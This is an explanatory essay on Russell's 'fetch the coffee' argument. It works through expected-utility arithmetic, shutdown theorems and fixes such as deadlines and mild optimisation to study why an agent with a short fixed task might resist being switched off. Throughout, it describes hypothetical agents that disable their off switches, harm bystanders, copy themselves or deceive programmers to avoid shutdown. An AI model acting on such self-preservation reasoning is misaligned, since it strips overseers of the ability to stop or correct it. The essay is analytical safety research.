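# The "can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" argument for shutdown resistance in short tasks

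## The argument and the ideas it relies on

The coffee argument is an AI safety argument about why a machine might stop people from switching it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, made it well known, and in *Human Compatible* he summarizes it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (Russell, 2019). It concerns a robot whose only instruction is to fetch a cup of coffee. The robot can't do this if it is switched off. If it can recognize this and can affect its off switch, the instruction gives it a reason to interfere with the switch, even if nobody has programmed it to fear death.

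Russell's larger worry is about machines that are far more capable than people and have ambitious goals. But the errand in the example takes perhaps ten minutes and has low stakes, and it is not obvious how much the argument shows about such a small task.

On a slide from a 2020 lecture, Russell, in *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, gives the robot two premises: it must fetch the coffee, and it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. From these the robot concludes that it must disable its off switch, and also that it must Taser all the other Starbucks customers. Two premises are too few to get there. With the unspoken assumptions filled in, the part about the switch runs like this:

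1. The robot has one objective, that the coffee arrives, and it treats that objective as settled.
2. If someone switches the robot off before it delivers, the coffee does not arrive.
3. There is some chance that someone will do this.
4. The robot understands points 2 and 3.
5. Some action open to the robot, such as disabling the switch, would lower that chance, and would help the errand more than it hurts it.
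6. The robot chooses whichever action makes the coffee most likely to arrive.

*Conclusion:* the robot will disable the switch rather than leave it alone, unless it finds something that serves the errand better still.

Each premise can fail. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as a system that people can always turn off, because it doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and has no way to prevent it. Premises 4 and 5 are therefore both false of MuZero. Premise 2 fails if a second robot is ready to take over the errand, because the objective is that coffee arrives, no matter which robot brings it.

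### The basic terms, applied to the errand

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions according to how well they serve an objective. A robot that compares two routes to the café and takes the quicker one is an agent, while a vending machine that drops a cup when a coin goes in hardly counts as one. We can say that the robot "wants" the coffee without implying that it has an inner life. Thornley points out that it is enough for the machine to act as if it wanted something, in the way MuZero acts as if it wanted to checkmate its opponent.

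A *fixed objective* is a goal the agent treats as fully known and not open to correction. If "deliver the coffee" is fixed, the robot learns nothing from a shout of "stop!" about whether delivering the coffee is a good idea. It treats the shout as a fact about its surroundings, like a locked door. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a magazine article adapted from the book, Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it.

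*Expected utility* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the robot assigns a value of 1 to the coffee arriving and 0 to it not arriving. Suppose also, using invented figures, that there is a 2% chance of someone switching the robot off on the way, and that it succeeds 95% of the time when nobody does. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.931. If it disables the switch, and doing so takes no time or resources, its expected utility is 0.95. The *gain from resisting* is the agent's expected utility if it resists shutdown minus its expected utility if it does not. Here the gain is 0.019, which is small but positive.

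A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only as a means to a final goal. The robot's final goal is to fetch the coffee. Reaching the café, having money to pay and staying switched on are instrumental goals. People have instrumental goals too. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which most people do reliably but nobody would call a drive.

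An *episode* is one run of a task, from the first action until the task ends and scoring stops. In the coffee example, it begins with the request and ends when the robot hands over the cup. Nothing that happens to the robot afterwards changes its score.

Researchers often write such a task down as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which models choice using states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards. The robot's states might be "in the office", "in the queue", "holding the cup" and "off". Its actions include walking, ordering and disabling the switch. It gets the reward when it delivers the coffee. Once the robot is in the "off" state, none of its actions can get it out, and this is all that "dead" means in the slogan. Russell sketched the errand as an MDP in a 2019 public exchange with other AI researchers, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between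 LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Last, *shutdown resistance* is any behaviour that makes it harder for people to switch an agent off when they want to. It takes two forms. *Prevention* happens before anyone has asked the agent to stop, as when the robot disables its switch before leaving the office. *Non-compliance* happens after the request, as when someone calls "stop" at the café door and the robot walks on to the counter. Russell's examples are nearly all prevention. The arithmetic also applies to non-compliance, where the robot usually gains more by resisting because the chance of shutdown if it obeys has risen from 2% to near certainty.

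### Where the argument came from

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell presents the coffee slogan in *Human Compatible* as the reason this may not work.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, listed self-protection among several tendencies to expect in advanced systems, alongside acquiring resources and guarding their goals from modification. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation of the same paper, gave the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very badly by its own measure, and it will work hard to avoid that. Omohundro expected the same robot to break into other computers, copy itself and steal resources. A later blog post,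 Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the self-protection argument to a single conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, then try not to be turned off. Omohundro thought this held for almost any simple goal, except "perverse" ones such as the goal of turning oneself off.

Bostrom gave the general claim its current name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some instrumental goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The paper's first example is self-preservation. If an agent's final goal extends "some way into the future", and surviving would let the agent do things later that make success more likely, then the agent would care about its survival instrumentally "to some degree", even with no intrinsic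 interest in it. Bostrom adds that software that can easily copy itself or switch bodies may have little reason to protect any particular copy, which generalizes the point about the second robot.

Russell wrote about the coffee robot in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in June 2016. The article says that a machine "cannot achieve its original purpose if it is dead". The familiar wording came later, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a paper that credits the article and models the switch as a game between a human and a robot. Russell's TED talk that year, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, brought the coffee robot to a much larger audience.

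The fullest statement of the argument is in *Human Compatible*, where Russell argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine will understand that it fails if someone switches it off before it finishes, so the objective of fetching coffee creates, "as a necessary subgoal", the objective of disabling the switch. Russell says the same of curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Isaac Asimov's fictional law requiring robots to protect their own existence is unnecessary, since almost any definite objective would have the same effect.

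The premises support the claim that disabling the off switch makes success more likely, but not that it is literally "necessary". A robot with a working off switch will usually still bring back the coffee, as it does 93% of the time in the invented figures above.

### Three claims that people run together

People who cite the slogan may have any of three claims in mind:

- The agent has *some* reason to avoid shutdown, because avoiding it would make the goal more likely.
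- The reason is strong enough to act on, once the agent has taken account of what resisting costs and of anything else it cares about.
- The reason is strong enough to justify drastic acts, by the agent's own standard: deceiving people, say, or hurting anyone who might reach for the switch.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) draws very similar distinctions while critiquing arguments that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad divides Bostrom's thesis into "Goal Realization", the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad then adds "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The drastic claim about coffee is more modest,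 since a robot that Tasers a queue of customers falls well short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of Thorstad's own goals. It does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

The coffee robot has no such scruples because it is stipulated to care only about fetching the coffee. If it has a reason to resist shutdown, it will therefore resist unless doing so hinders the errand enough to outweigh the gain. Suppose that disabling the switch takes a few minutes and the café is about to close, so that the chance of success falls to 92%. That is below the 93.1% chance it has if it leaves the switch alone, so it doesn't resist. But the stipulation also limits the example to agents that reliably maximise a single fixed objective,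 and Thorstad notes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents fit even the general picture of a system optimising goals.

The original versions of the argument differ in strength. Bostrom's "to some degree" commits him only to the claim that the machine has some reason to avoid shutdown. Russell usually goes further. In a 2020 podcast discussion with Woodson, he holds that a machine with a fixed objective would *never* let anyone switch it off, because then it would fail. The Scientific American article goes in one sentence from a strong incentive to succeed, to disabling the switch, to "exterminating anyone who might interfere with its mission". The six premises above do not support that last step. Attacking the other customers could itself disrupt the errand (the staff might call the police, or shut the shop), and whether it raises or lowers the chance of getting coffee depends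 on facts that the slogan leaves out.

### Why a short task is the hard test

Omohundro's chess robot can always play another game, and a machine computing pi can always compute another digit. Staying on matters a great deal for goals like these because every further hour of operation is worth something. A machine with a limited job might behave quite differently if the incentive to stay on comes from the goal being open-ended. The coffee errand lacks most of the features that might explain that incentive. The task is modest and needs no long plan, and the robot has no stake in its own future once the cup is on the desk.

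The argument also does not assume that the machine wishes to live. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is among the critics who have focused on this point, arguing that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies, in the article on the "standard model", that the instinct is irrelevant, because death is not bad for the machine in itself and the machine avoids it only because it is hard to achieve objectives when dead. If that answer works for a ten-minute errand, the argument needs very few assumptions. If it fails there, it might still hold for a machine that runs a power grid for thirty years, so the failure would narrow the argument without refuting it.

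Critics and designers have offered four main replies. In the 2019 exchange, LeCun argued that the incentive to resist shutdown ends with the task, so you can turn the robot off once it has brought the coffee. A second reply is that with so little at stake, the incentive is too weak for the agent to act on. Russell's own remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want, so that a person's attempt to switch it off becomes evidence that it should stop. The fourth reply is that designers can write the stop request into the goal, so that stopping when asked counts as doing the job.

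## Why a fixed objective gives a reason to disable the switch

The coffee argument is strongest as arithmetic. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a toy MDP in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A "human" in the same world has "some probability, however small" of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell claims that the best way to fetch the coffee always includes pressing that button.

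### The toy problem, step by step

Russell left out the states and the numbers, but they are easy to fill in. The robot starts in the office and can either set out at once or press the button first. If it sets out with the human still active, the human switches it off on the way with probability *p*, in which case it earns 0. If it stays on, it delivers the coffee with probability *q* and earns 1. Otherwise it fails for some ordinary reason, such as a broken espresso machine, and earns 0. Pressing the button reduces *p* to zero and changes nothing else.

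A robot that has got past the human can expect a reward of *q*, and a robot in the "off" state can expect 0. So a robot that sets out with the human active can expect (1 − *p*) × *q*, while one that presses the button first can expect *q*, which is *pq* more.

Suppose that *p* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.95 (invented figures again, with a higher risk of shutdown than the earlier 2%). Leaving the human alone is worth 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. Pressing the button is worth 0.95. If interfering costs the robot something, call the cost *c* and measure it in the same units, so that a *c* of 0.01 means giving up one chance in a hundred of delivering the coffee. Then:

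gain from resisting = *pq* − *c* = 0.0475 − *c*

In Russell's MDP *c* is zero, so the gain is positive whenever *p* and *q* are both positive. If the risk of shutdown were one in a million, the gain would be worth less than a millionth of a cup of coffee, but the robot would still press the button because it picks whichever option has the highest expected reward.

The gain also rises with *q*, so a robot that is better at its job gains more by removing the risk of shutdown. A robot that delivers the coffee one time in ten gains only 0.005 by removing a 5% risk, because it would probably have failed anyway.

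The robot presses the button for any *p* above zero only if pressing it doesn't reduce the reward. Many MDPs discount later rewards, so even a short delay reduces it. If each step of delay shrinks the reward by 1%, and pressing the button takes one step, the robot presses it only when *p* is above 1%.

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist and LeCun's co-author on the article under discussion, asked why switching off the human would be optimal. He argued that a robot that was not all-powerful would risk retaliation, perhaps from "protector robots" built to guard people. An all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button is optimal in the MDP he had defined, and that getting a different answer from a different MDP is no objection.

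Russell is right about the MDP, and Zador is right that the real world may not resemble it. The risk of retaliation makes attacking the human less worthwhile, and once *c* exceeds *pq* the robot does better to leave the human alone. But the force field is itself a form of shutdown resistance. As Russell pointed out, a robot that nobody can ever switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Zador's objection is therefore a reason to doubt that the robot would attack the human, but the robot still has an incentive to prevent shutdown.

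No reward in Russell's MDP depends on what happens to the human. A button that jams the off switch would therefore be worth exactly as much to the robot as one that disables its owner.

### When the arithmetic applies

The formula assumes that being off is worth nothing to the robot. More generally, the gain is *p* times the difference between the score the robot expects if it stays on and the score it expects if it is off, minus *c*. Written this way, the gain is positive only under four conditions:

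- **The robot's model of the world includes the switch.** The *p* in the formula is the robot's own estimate, so for a system like MuZero it is effectively zero, whatever the real risk.
- **The robot can affect the switch.**
- **Shutdown lowers its expected score.** Suppose a backup robot would take over and succeed 90% of the time. The gain falls to 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.90) − *c*, or 0.0025 − *c*. If the backup would succeed 99% of the time, the first robot does better by its own measure if someone switches it off.
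- **Nothing else in the objective counts against interfering,** or at least nothing heavy enough to cancel the gain.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive gain from disabling the switch is not enough to produce resistance. The system also needs a policy that takes that action.

*The Off-Switch Game* shows that a robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. The human and the robot in the game have the same goal, so a perfectly rational human would press the switch only when stopping served that goal better, and the robot would gain nothing by disabling it. Real people press the wrong button, change their minds, or want something besides the coffee, so the robot can gain by disabling the switch.

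### Thornley's theorem

Thornley proves a version of the coffee robot result with weaker assumptions than expected utility maximisation. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, which makes one less likely, or try to cause a press, which makes one more likely. It shuts down immediately if the button is pressed and carries on otherwise. Its choice affects only the probability of each branch, not what happens within it, so interfering makes neither outcome worse for the agent, as in Russell's MDP.

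Thornley's first theorem is that an agent which prefers what it expects after an unpressed button to what it expects after a pressed one will reliably try to prevent the press. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. There are six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on which other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what would follow each action and judging the action by that.
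- It does not care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a correspondingly lower chance of B.

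Thornley's proof depends mostly on the last assumption. Because the agent doesn't care about tampering as such, staying on after tampering is as good to it as staying on without tampering. It is effectively choosing between different chances of the same two outcomes, and preventing the press gives it the best chance of the one it prefers. The coffee robot prefers a 95% chance of coffee to no coffee, so it prevents the press. The proof doesn't require figures for how much the agent values anything.

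Designers would most like to violate the assumption about tampering, by training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that anyone could yet be confident that this dislike was general enough or strong enough.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. A request can change what an agent prefers because it is evidence that carrying on might be harmful, and because it gives an agent that cares about people's wishes a reason to comply. This is a fair criticism of anyone who applies the theorem to agents in general, but it doesn't apply to the coffee robot, because the robot's objective is fixed.

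The first theorem also leaves open whether an agent will have any preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents usually will. For example, an agent's job might be to discover facts, and it can discover between zero and five in either a short run or a long one. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways of pairing a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are transitive and it can compare every pair, it can be indifferent about at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it has some reason to influence when shutdown comes.

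But that reason can also make the agent want the button pressed, because it might well prefer a short run with five facts to a long run with one.

### Does it hold for any goal?

In a Vanity Fair interview that LeCun quoted in the 2019 debate, Russell said that a machine has a reason to preserve its own existence if you give it "any goal whatsoever". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, restates the coffee argument more cautiously, saying that staying alive is useful for almost any final goal. The obvious exception is a machine whose goal is to be off, but some much more ordinary objectives are exceptions too.

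*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and a variant that knows its environment from the start. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards. It proves that, for an agent that maximises reward, death is equivalent to permanently entering a state with zero reward.

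Whether death is bad for the agent therefore depends on how zero compares with the rewards it would get by staying alive. If rewards are never negative, and staying alive offers some reward, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain immediate death. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is enough to turn the first behaviour into the second. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but here it does because the value of death stays at zero.

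The same thing can happen to the coffee robot. A designer who wants the coffee quickly might deduct a point for every minute until it arrives. Suppose the errand takes ten minutes and always succeeds, and compare finishing it with being off from the start:

| How the designer scores the errand | Score for finishing | Score for being off from the start | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for the coffee | 1 | 0 | Staying on |
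| Minus 1 per minute; scoring stops at shutdown | −10 | 0 | Being off |
| Minus 1 per minute, plus 20 for the coffee; scoring stops at shutdown | 10 | 0 | Staying on |
| Minus 1 per minute until the coffee arrives, for up to an hour, even if the robot is off | −10 | −60 | Staying on |

Under the second rule, removing a 5% chance of shutdown before setting out changes the robot's expected score by 0.05 × (−10), or −0.5, even if interfering carries no penalty. The robot would expect a higher score from pressing its own off switch. All four designers want the same cup of coffee, but their rules differ in whether the robot expects to score more from the rest of the errand than from being off, and a designer can determine that by accident.

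Designers of learning algorithms have made this mistake. *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of diagnostic tests for such algorithms, notes that many imitation-learning programs wrongly assign a value of zero to states that end an episode. One of its tests is a Markov decision process with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or step into the third and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards ending early will look good in the −1 version and bad in the +1 version, regardless of what it has learned.

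*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the effect in trained agents. Agents trained on positive rewards failed to learn the task in every environment tested, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Episodes were shorter with negative rewards, which caused no problem where finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. In an environment with several ways to end an episode, agents trained on negative rewards ended episodes sooner than those trained on neutral rewards, but succeeded less often. Ending an episode affected these agents' scores in the same way that shutdown affects the coffee robot's, although they had no off switch to protect.

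Martin and colleagues warn that it would be naive to expect every agent to behave like theirs, which no real computer could run. But another of their results bears on *p*. An agent that learns only from its own experience never observes its own death, so each risk it survives makes its surroundings look safer. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the course it is following shrinks towards zero even when the danger is real. A coffee robot that learned about shutdown only in this way would grow more confident with every errand that it would not be shut down, and its expected gain from resisting would eventually be too small to outweigh even a slight loss. A real robot would probably be better informed, because its owners can switch it back on and it may have been told about the switch.

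### From any goal to most goals

Perhaps the claim should be that most goals, rather than all, give an agent a reason to disable the switch. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests this by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second, so the claim has to be about probability rather than number. Gallow concludes that we should not think Sia more likely than not to make choices that promote her own survival. There is a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, but Gallow distinguishes this from a bias towards survival.

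Alexander Turner and colleagues had reached a conclusion that supports Russell's argument much more. Thorstad explains their theorem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The "off" state leads only to itself, while staying on leads to many states. If any assignment of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for a state the agent can reach only by staying on produces an assignment that favours staying on. There are usually several states to swap with, so in this sense most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

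Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent never leaves once it enters. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour going there, by the same counting argument. You might answer that a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and would not be swayed by how many there are. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer, but it undermines the original theorem, which also relied on counting states.

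Neither way of counting helps much with the coffee case, because people don't choose a robot's errands at random. Gallow also discusses an errand in which Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving her own mind would only delay the delivery, so Gallow dismisses both. Gallow doesn't dismiss staying on, and could hardly do so, since Sia can't deliver the milk if she is off.

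We can expect the condition about scores to hold for useful machines for a simpler reason. If a robot maximises a fixed objective and can easily reach its own off switch, it will switch itself off whenever that scores higher than doing the errand. So if it keeps working, the rest of the errand must score at least as high as being off. This doesn't establish the condition for "any goal whatsoever", but it covers most of the fixed objectives that people would want to give such a robot.

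### Agents with more than one goal

So far the robot has had only one goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that this hides a gap in the usual argument. Survival can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken together. An agent might also value human well-being or people's preferences, and these could conflict with its staying on. To predict what it will do, we would need to know its goals, how much weight each has, and how it balances them when they conflict.

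Suppose the robot values the coffee at 1 and counts tampering with the switch as a loss of 0.1. With *c* at zero, its gain from resisting is 0.0475 − 0.1 = −0.0525, so it leaves the switch alone. If it counts tampering as a loss of only 0.02, the gain is 0.0275 and it disables the switch. A loss large enough to prevent tampering when *p* is 5% may be too small once someone is walking towards the switch, because *p* is then higher.

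Extra goals can also strengthen the incentive to disable the switch. Suppose the robot has a second errand, worth as much as the first and just as likely to succeed, which it will also miss if someone switches it off on the way to the café. The gain before subtracting *c* doubles, so the net gain becomes 0.095 − *c*. More work gives the robot more reason to stay on, while caring about the people who might want it off gives it less.

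The formula still works despite Thorstad's objection, because a fixed objective can have several parts and the formula can include them all. But the objection does mean that we can't tell from the coffee alone whether the gain from disabling the switch is positive or negative.

### How much the derivation establishes

The argument establishes the weakest of the three claims that people conflate, which is that the agent has some reason to avoid shutdown. Any agent has such a reason if it expects to score better by staying on than by being off and knows of a way to affect the switch. The task does not have to be long or important, and a ten-minute errand is enough.

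A reason to disable the switch does not establish that the agent will disable it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a strong version of the incentive, on which people who can override an agent are a liability to it whatever its goal. The paper claims to avoid part of Gallow's criticism by deriving this without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. But it concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". In Russell's MDP the prediction follows because interfering carries no penalty and the robot has no competing concerns. Predicting what a robot in an actual office would do requires estimating the penalty *c* and finding out what else the robot cares about. If *p* is 5%, a penalty of five percentage points would be enough to make it leave the switch alone.

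The derivation doesn't support the claim about drastic acts, because the only action available to Russell's robot is switching off a human.

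## The view that maximising the chance of success makes small tasks dangerous

Russell's toy problem gives the robot only one way to interfere, so it can't show how far a robot with more options would go. Bostrom and two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that such a robot might go to extraordinary lengths even for a small task, because an agent that maximises its chance of success can nearly always find some way to raise that chance a little further.

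### The cauldron and the paperclips

Yudkowsky and Soares both use a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. In a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky gives the broom a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

Even with only one cauldron to fill and no bonus for a second, the broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. There may be a slow leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim, so one more bucket could always help. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) gives the example of a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has resources to spare. It will keep looking for ways to use them to raise the probability.

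Soares traces the flood to two mistakes. Mickey left things he cares about, such as a dry workshop, out of the broom's score. He also programmed the broom to maximise its expected score, which turned a bounded goal into an open-ended one. The flood requires both mistakes. If the score included a heavy penalty for wet floors, even a maximising broom would stop pouring when the risk of a spill outweighed the gain. A broom that was indifferent to floors would stop at the brim if it didn't try very hard. The broom doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser, either. Soares's version searches for a while and takes a high-scoring action, since no real agent has time to evaluate every possibility.

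Bostrom makes the same argument about paperclips in the book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes the main step: a machine that reasons sensibly about evidence never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed. If it is told to make at least a million paperclips, it keeps making them in case it has fallen short. If it is told to make exactly a million, extra paperclips would spoil the result, so it counts and recounts them in case it miscounted or has false memories of making them. Bostrom imagines it building an enormous computer to look for obscure ways it could have failed. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, gives the same argument with ten paperclips.

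In an earlier version, where the order was for 32 paperclips, Bostrom specified that the machine goes on testing only if the tests use up nothing it values and no other action has a higher expected utility. The million-paperclip example also depends on the machine being able to correct any mistake it finds, such as by making one more paperclip if it counts 999,999. Otherwise, checking would not raise the chance of success, and the machine would have no reason to count.

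### What another nine is worth

Suppose the coffee robot has a 0.999 chance of delivering, and some precaution would raise this to 0.9999. If coffee is worth 1 and no coffee is worth 0, the precaution raises the robot's expected utility by only 0.0009. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on a website about AI alignment, makes the same comparison for an AI that has to paint one car pink. A maximiser prefers the higher chance, however small the difference. The robot will therefore take the precaution even if it costs a great deal of money or frightens everyone in the building, as long as its objective doesn't count these effects and they don't make the coffee less likely to arrive.

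The next improvement, from 0.9999 to 0.99999, is worth only a tenth as much, and all the improvements beyond 0.999 are worth at most 0.001 in total. The robot will therefore eventually stop taking precautions if each one carries a fixed penalty. If that penalty is as bad for the robot as losing a 0.00005 chance (one in 20,000) of delivering the coffee, the robot will raise its chance of success to 0.9999 and then to 0.99999, but it will stop there because the next step would gain only 0.000009.

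For the effort to be endless, the robot must never be certain of success, and it must always have something left to do that helps more than it hurts. Arbital's condition for an agent to use up all the energy in the universe is similarly strong, because it requires that whatever the agent expects to happen, spending slightly more energy leads to something it prefers. That may hold for a superintelligence with a galaxy's resources, but it is less plausible for a robot holding a cup of coffee, because inspecting the cup for the hundredth time is more likely to spill the coffee than to reveal a problem.

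Gallow similarly argues that an ability is never a disadvantage if acquiring it has no drawbacks, but that this gives us no more reason to expect superintelligent machines to seek power than to expect them to dance the Macarena. Gallow is also suspicious of the claim that pursuing such things has fewer drawbacks for an agent as it gets cleverer. A drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so the claim is partly about the agent's desires. This is less of a problem for the coffee argument, where the robot's goal is given.

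Soares retells Russell's slogan with an innocent-looking example. A robot going to the supermarket for milk takes the safer of two paths, because it can't fetch the milk if it's dead. If the robot chooses that path only because it makes the milk more likely to arrive, it has the same reason to prefer a disabled off switch to a working one.

The off switch also becomes more prominent as the robot improves. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that someone switches it off on the way, and that the robot gets steadily better at everything else:

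| Chance of success if nobody switches it off | Overall chance of success | Shutdown's share of the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.949 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 0.989 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 0.9989 | 91% |

Removing the risk of shutdown adds almost the same amount to the robot's chance of success in every row, from 0.00095 in the first to just under 0.001 in the last. A clumsy robot with a few spare minutes would gain more by practising carrying cups. By the last row, though, there is almost nothing else left to improve. While the 0.1% risk of shutdown remains, the robot's chance of success can't exceed 0.999 however carefully it makes the coffee, so it can reach 0.9999 only by reducing that risk.

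This gives some support to Soares's view that the problem gets worse with capability. Soares gives a different reason, which is that more capable systems are more likely to find creative ways to avoid shutdown, such as copying themselves to the internet or tricking their programmers into thinking they are safer. In the MIRI talk, Yudkowsky points out that the broom could make more brooms, so that the cauldron gets filled even if something happens to the original. A backup robot provided by the owners reduces the first robot's gain from resisting. But if the robot makes its own backup, it can leave its switch alone, and people can no longer use that switch to stop the whole errand.

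*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) restates the general worry for current AI. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The paper argues that restricting a system's autonomy rules out some of its highest-scoring options, so strong optimisation favours resisting the restrictions. It concludes that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose models. The argument is about powerful, general agents, and would apply to a coffee errand only because such an agent might be running it.

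In principle, a pure maximiser wouldn't reject any precaution for being too extreme. This makes the drastic version of the coffee argument more plausible but doesn't establish it, because quietly jamming the off button may well give the robot a better chance of getting the coffee than Tasering the other people in the queue.

### Whether a deadline helps

Gallow's task of fetching milk as soon as possible looks like a counterexample to this view, because hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. One reply is that Sia might hoard them afterwards, converting the Earth into computers to confirm that she had delivered the milk. "As soon as possible" means that the delivery comes first, but it doesn't specify when the task is finished.

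The reply works if late milk is better than no milk, which is how most people would understand the request. In that case, there is always a tiny chance that Sia only imagined the delivery and could still deliver the milk.

The same reasoning suggests adding a deadline to the order. If the order is for milk within the next ten minutes, then after ten minutes Sia has either succeeded or failed, and nothing she does can change which. She therefore has no reason to check for mistakes. An order for a million paperclips by the end of today would work the same way. On this view, the goal needs a time limit as well as a limit on quantity.

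That is nearly right, but it relies on Sia being certain of the time. She could doubt her clock, just as Bostrom's machine can doubt its memory. A one-in-a-billion chance that the ten minutes aren't up would be enough to keep a strict maximiser working, provided that carrying on had no downside for it. The deadline therefore leaves an extremely small incentive to continue. The people in charge would probably do better to end the run themselves when time is up than to rely on the agent to stop on its own.

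Developers can also put a time limit into training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses "myopic" training, which updates the system only on outcomes within a limited time horizon. It warns that a naive version might produce agents that can't plan far ahead, which would rule out many uses. Such agents could still do short tasks like fetching coffee.

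None of this removes the incentive *before* the deadline. With the figures used for Russell's toy problem, disabling the switch still gains the robot 0.0475. A deadline can even add to the incentive. Suppose someone wants to pause the robot for fifteen minutes while a cleaner mops up a spill. Without a deadline, the pause only makes the coffee late, which doesn't matter to the robot's objective, but with a ten-minute limit it guarantees failure. The robot then has as much incentive to avoid being paused as to avoid being switched off for good.

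A deadline leaves less time for slow precautions. A robot that needs nine of its ten minutes for the errand can't spend two of them rewiring its off switch. *Superintelligence 12* similarly observes that short time horizons, and goals that take few resources to fulfil, make large investments in infrastructure less worthwhile than getting on with the job. Building the planet-sized computer is therefore no longer a sensible plan, but quickly jamming the off switch might still be.

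A goal that repeats may also avoid endless checking. Suppose a machine has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. If it seized the world's resources to recount this year's batch, people might fight back and put next year's batch at risk. That risk is surely larger than the chance of an error surviving thousands of recounts. But a yearly quota also gives the machine a reason to still be running next year, so a single task with a deadline is less likely to make it resist shutdown.

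### Settling for good enough

The other proposed fixes change how the agent chooses. Arbital calls their aim *mild optimisation*. An AI told to paint one car pink would do so and then stop, without trying to become slightly more certain that it had succeeded. Soares also considers rewriting the broom's score to include a suspend button, which would instead build the stop request into the goal.

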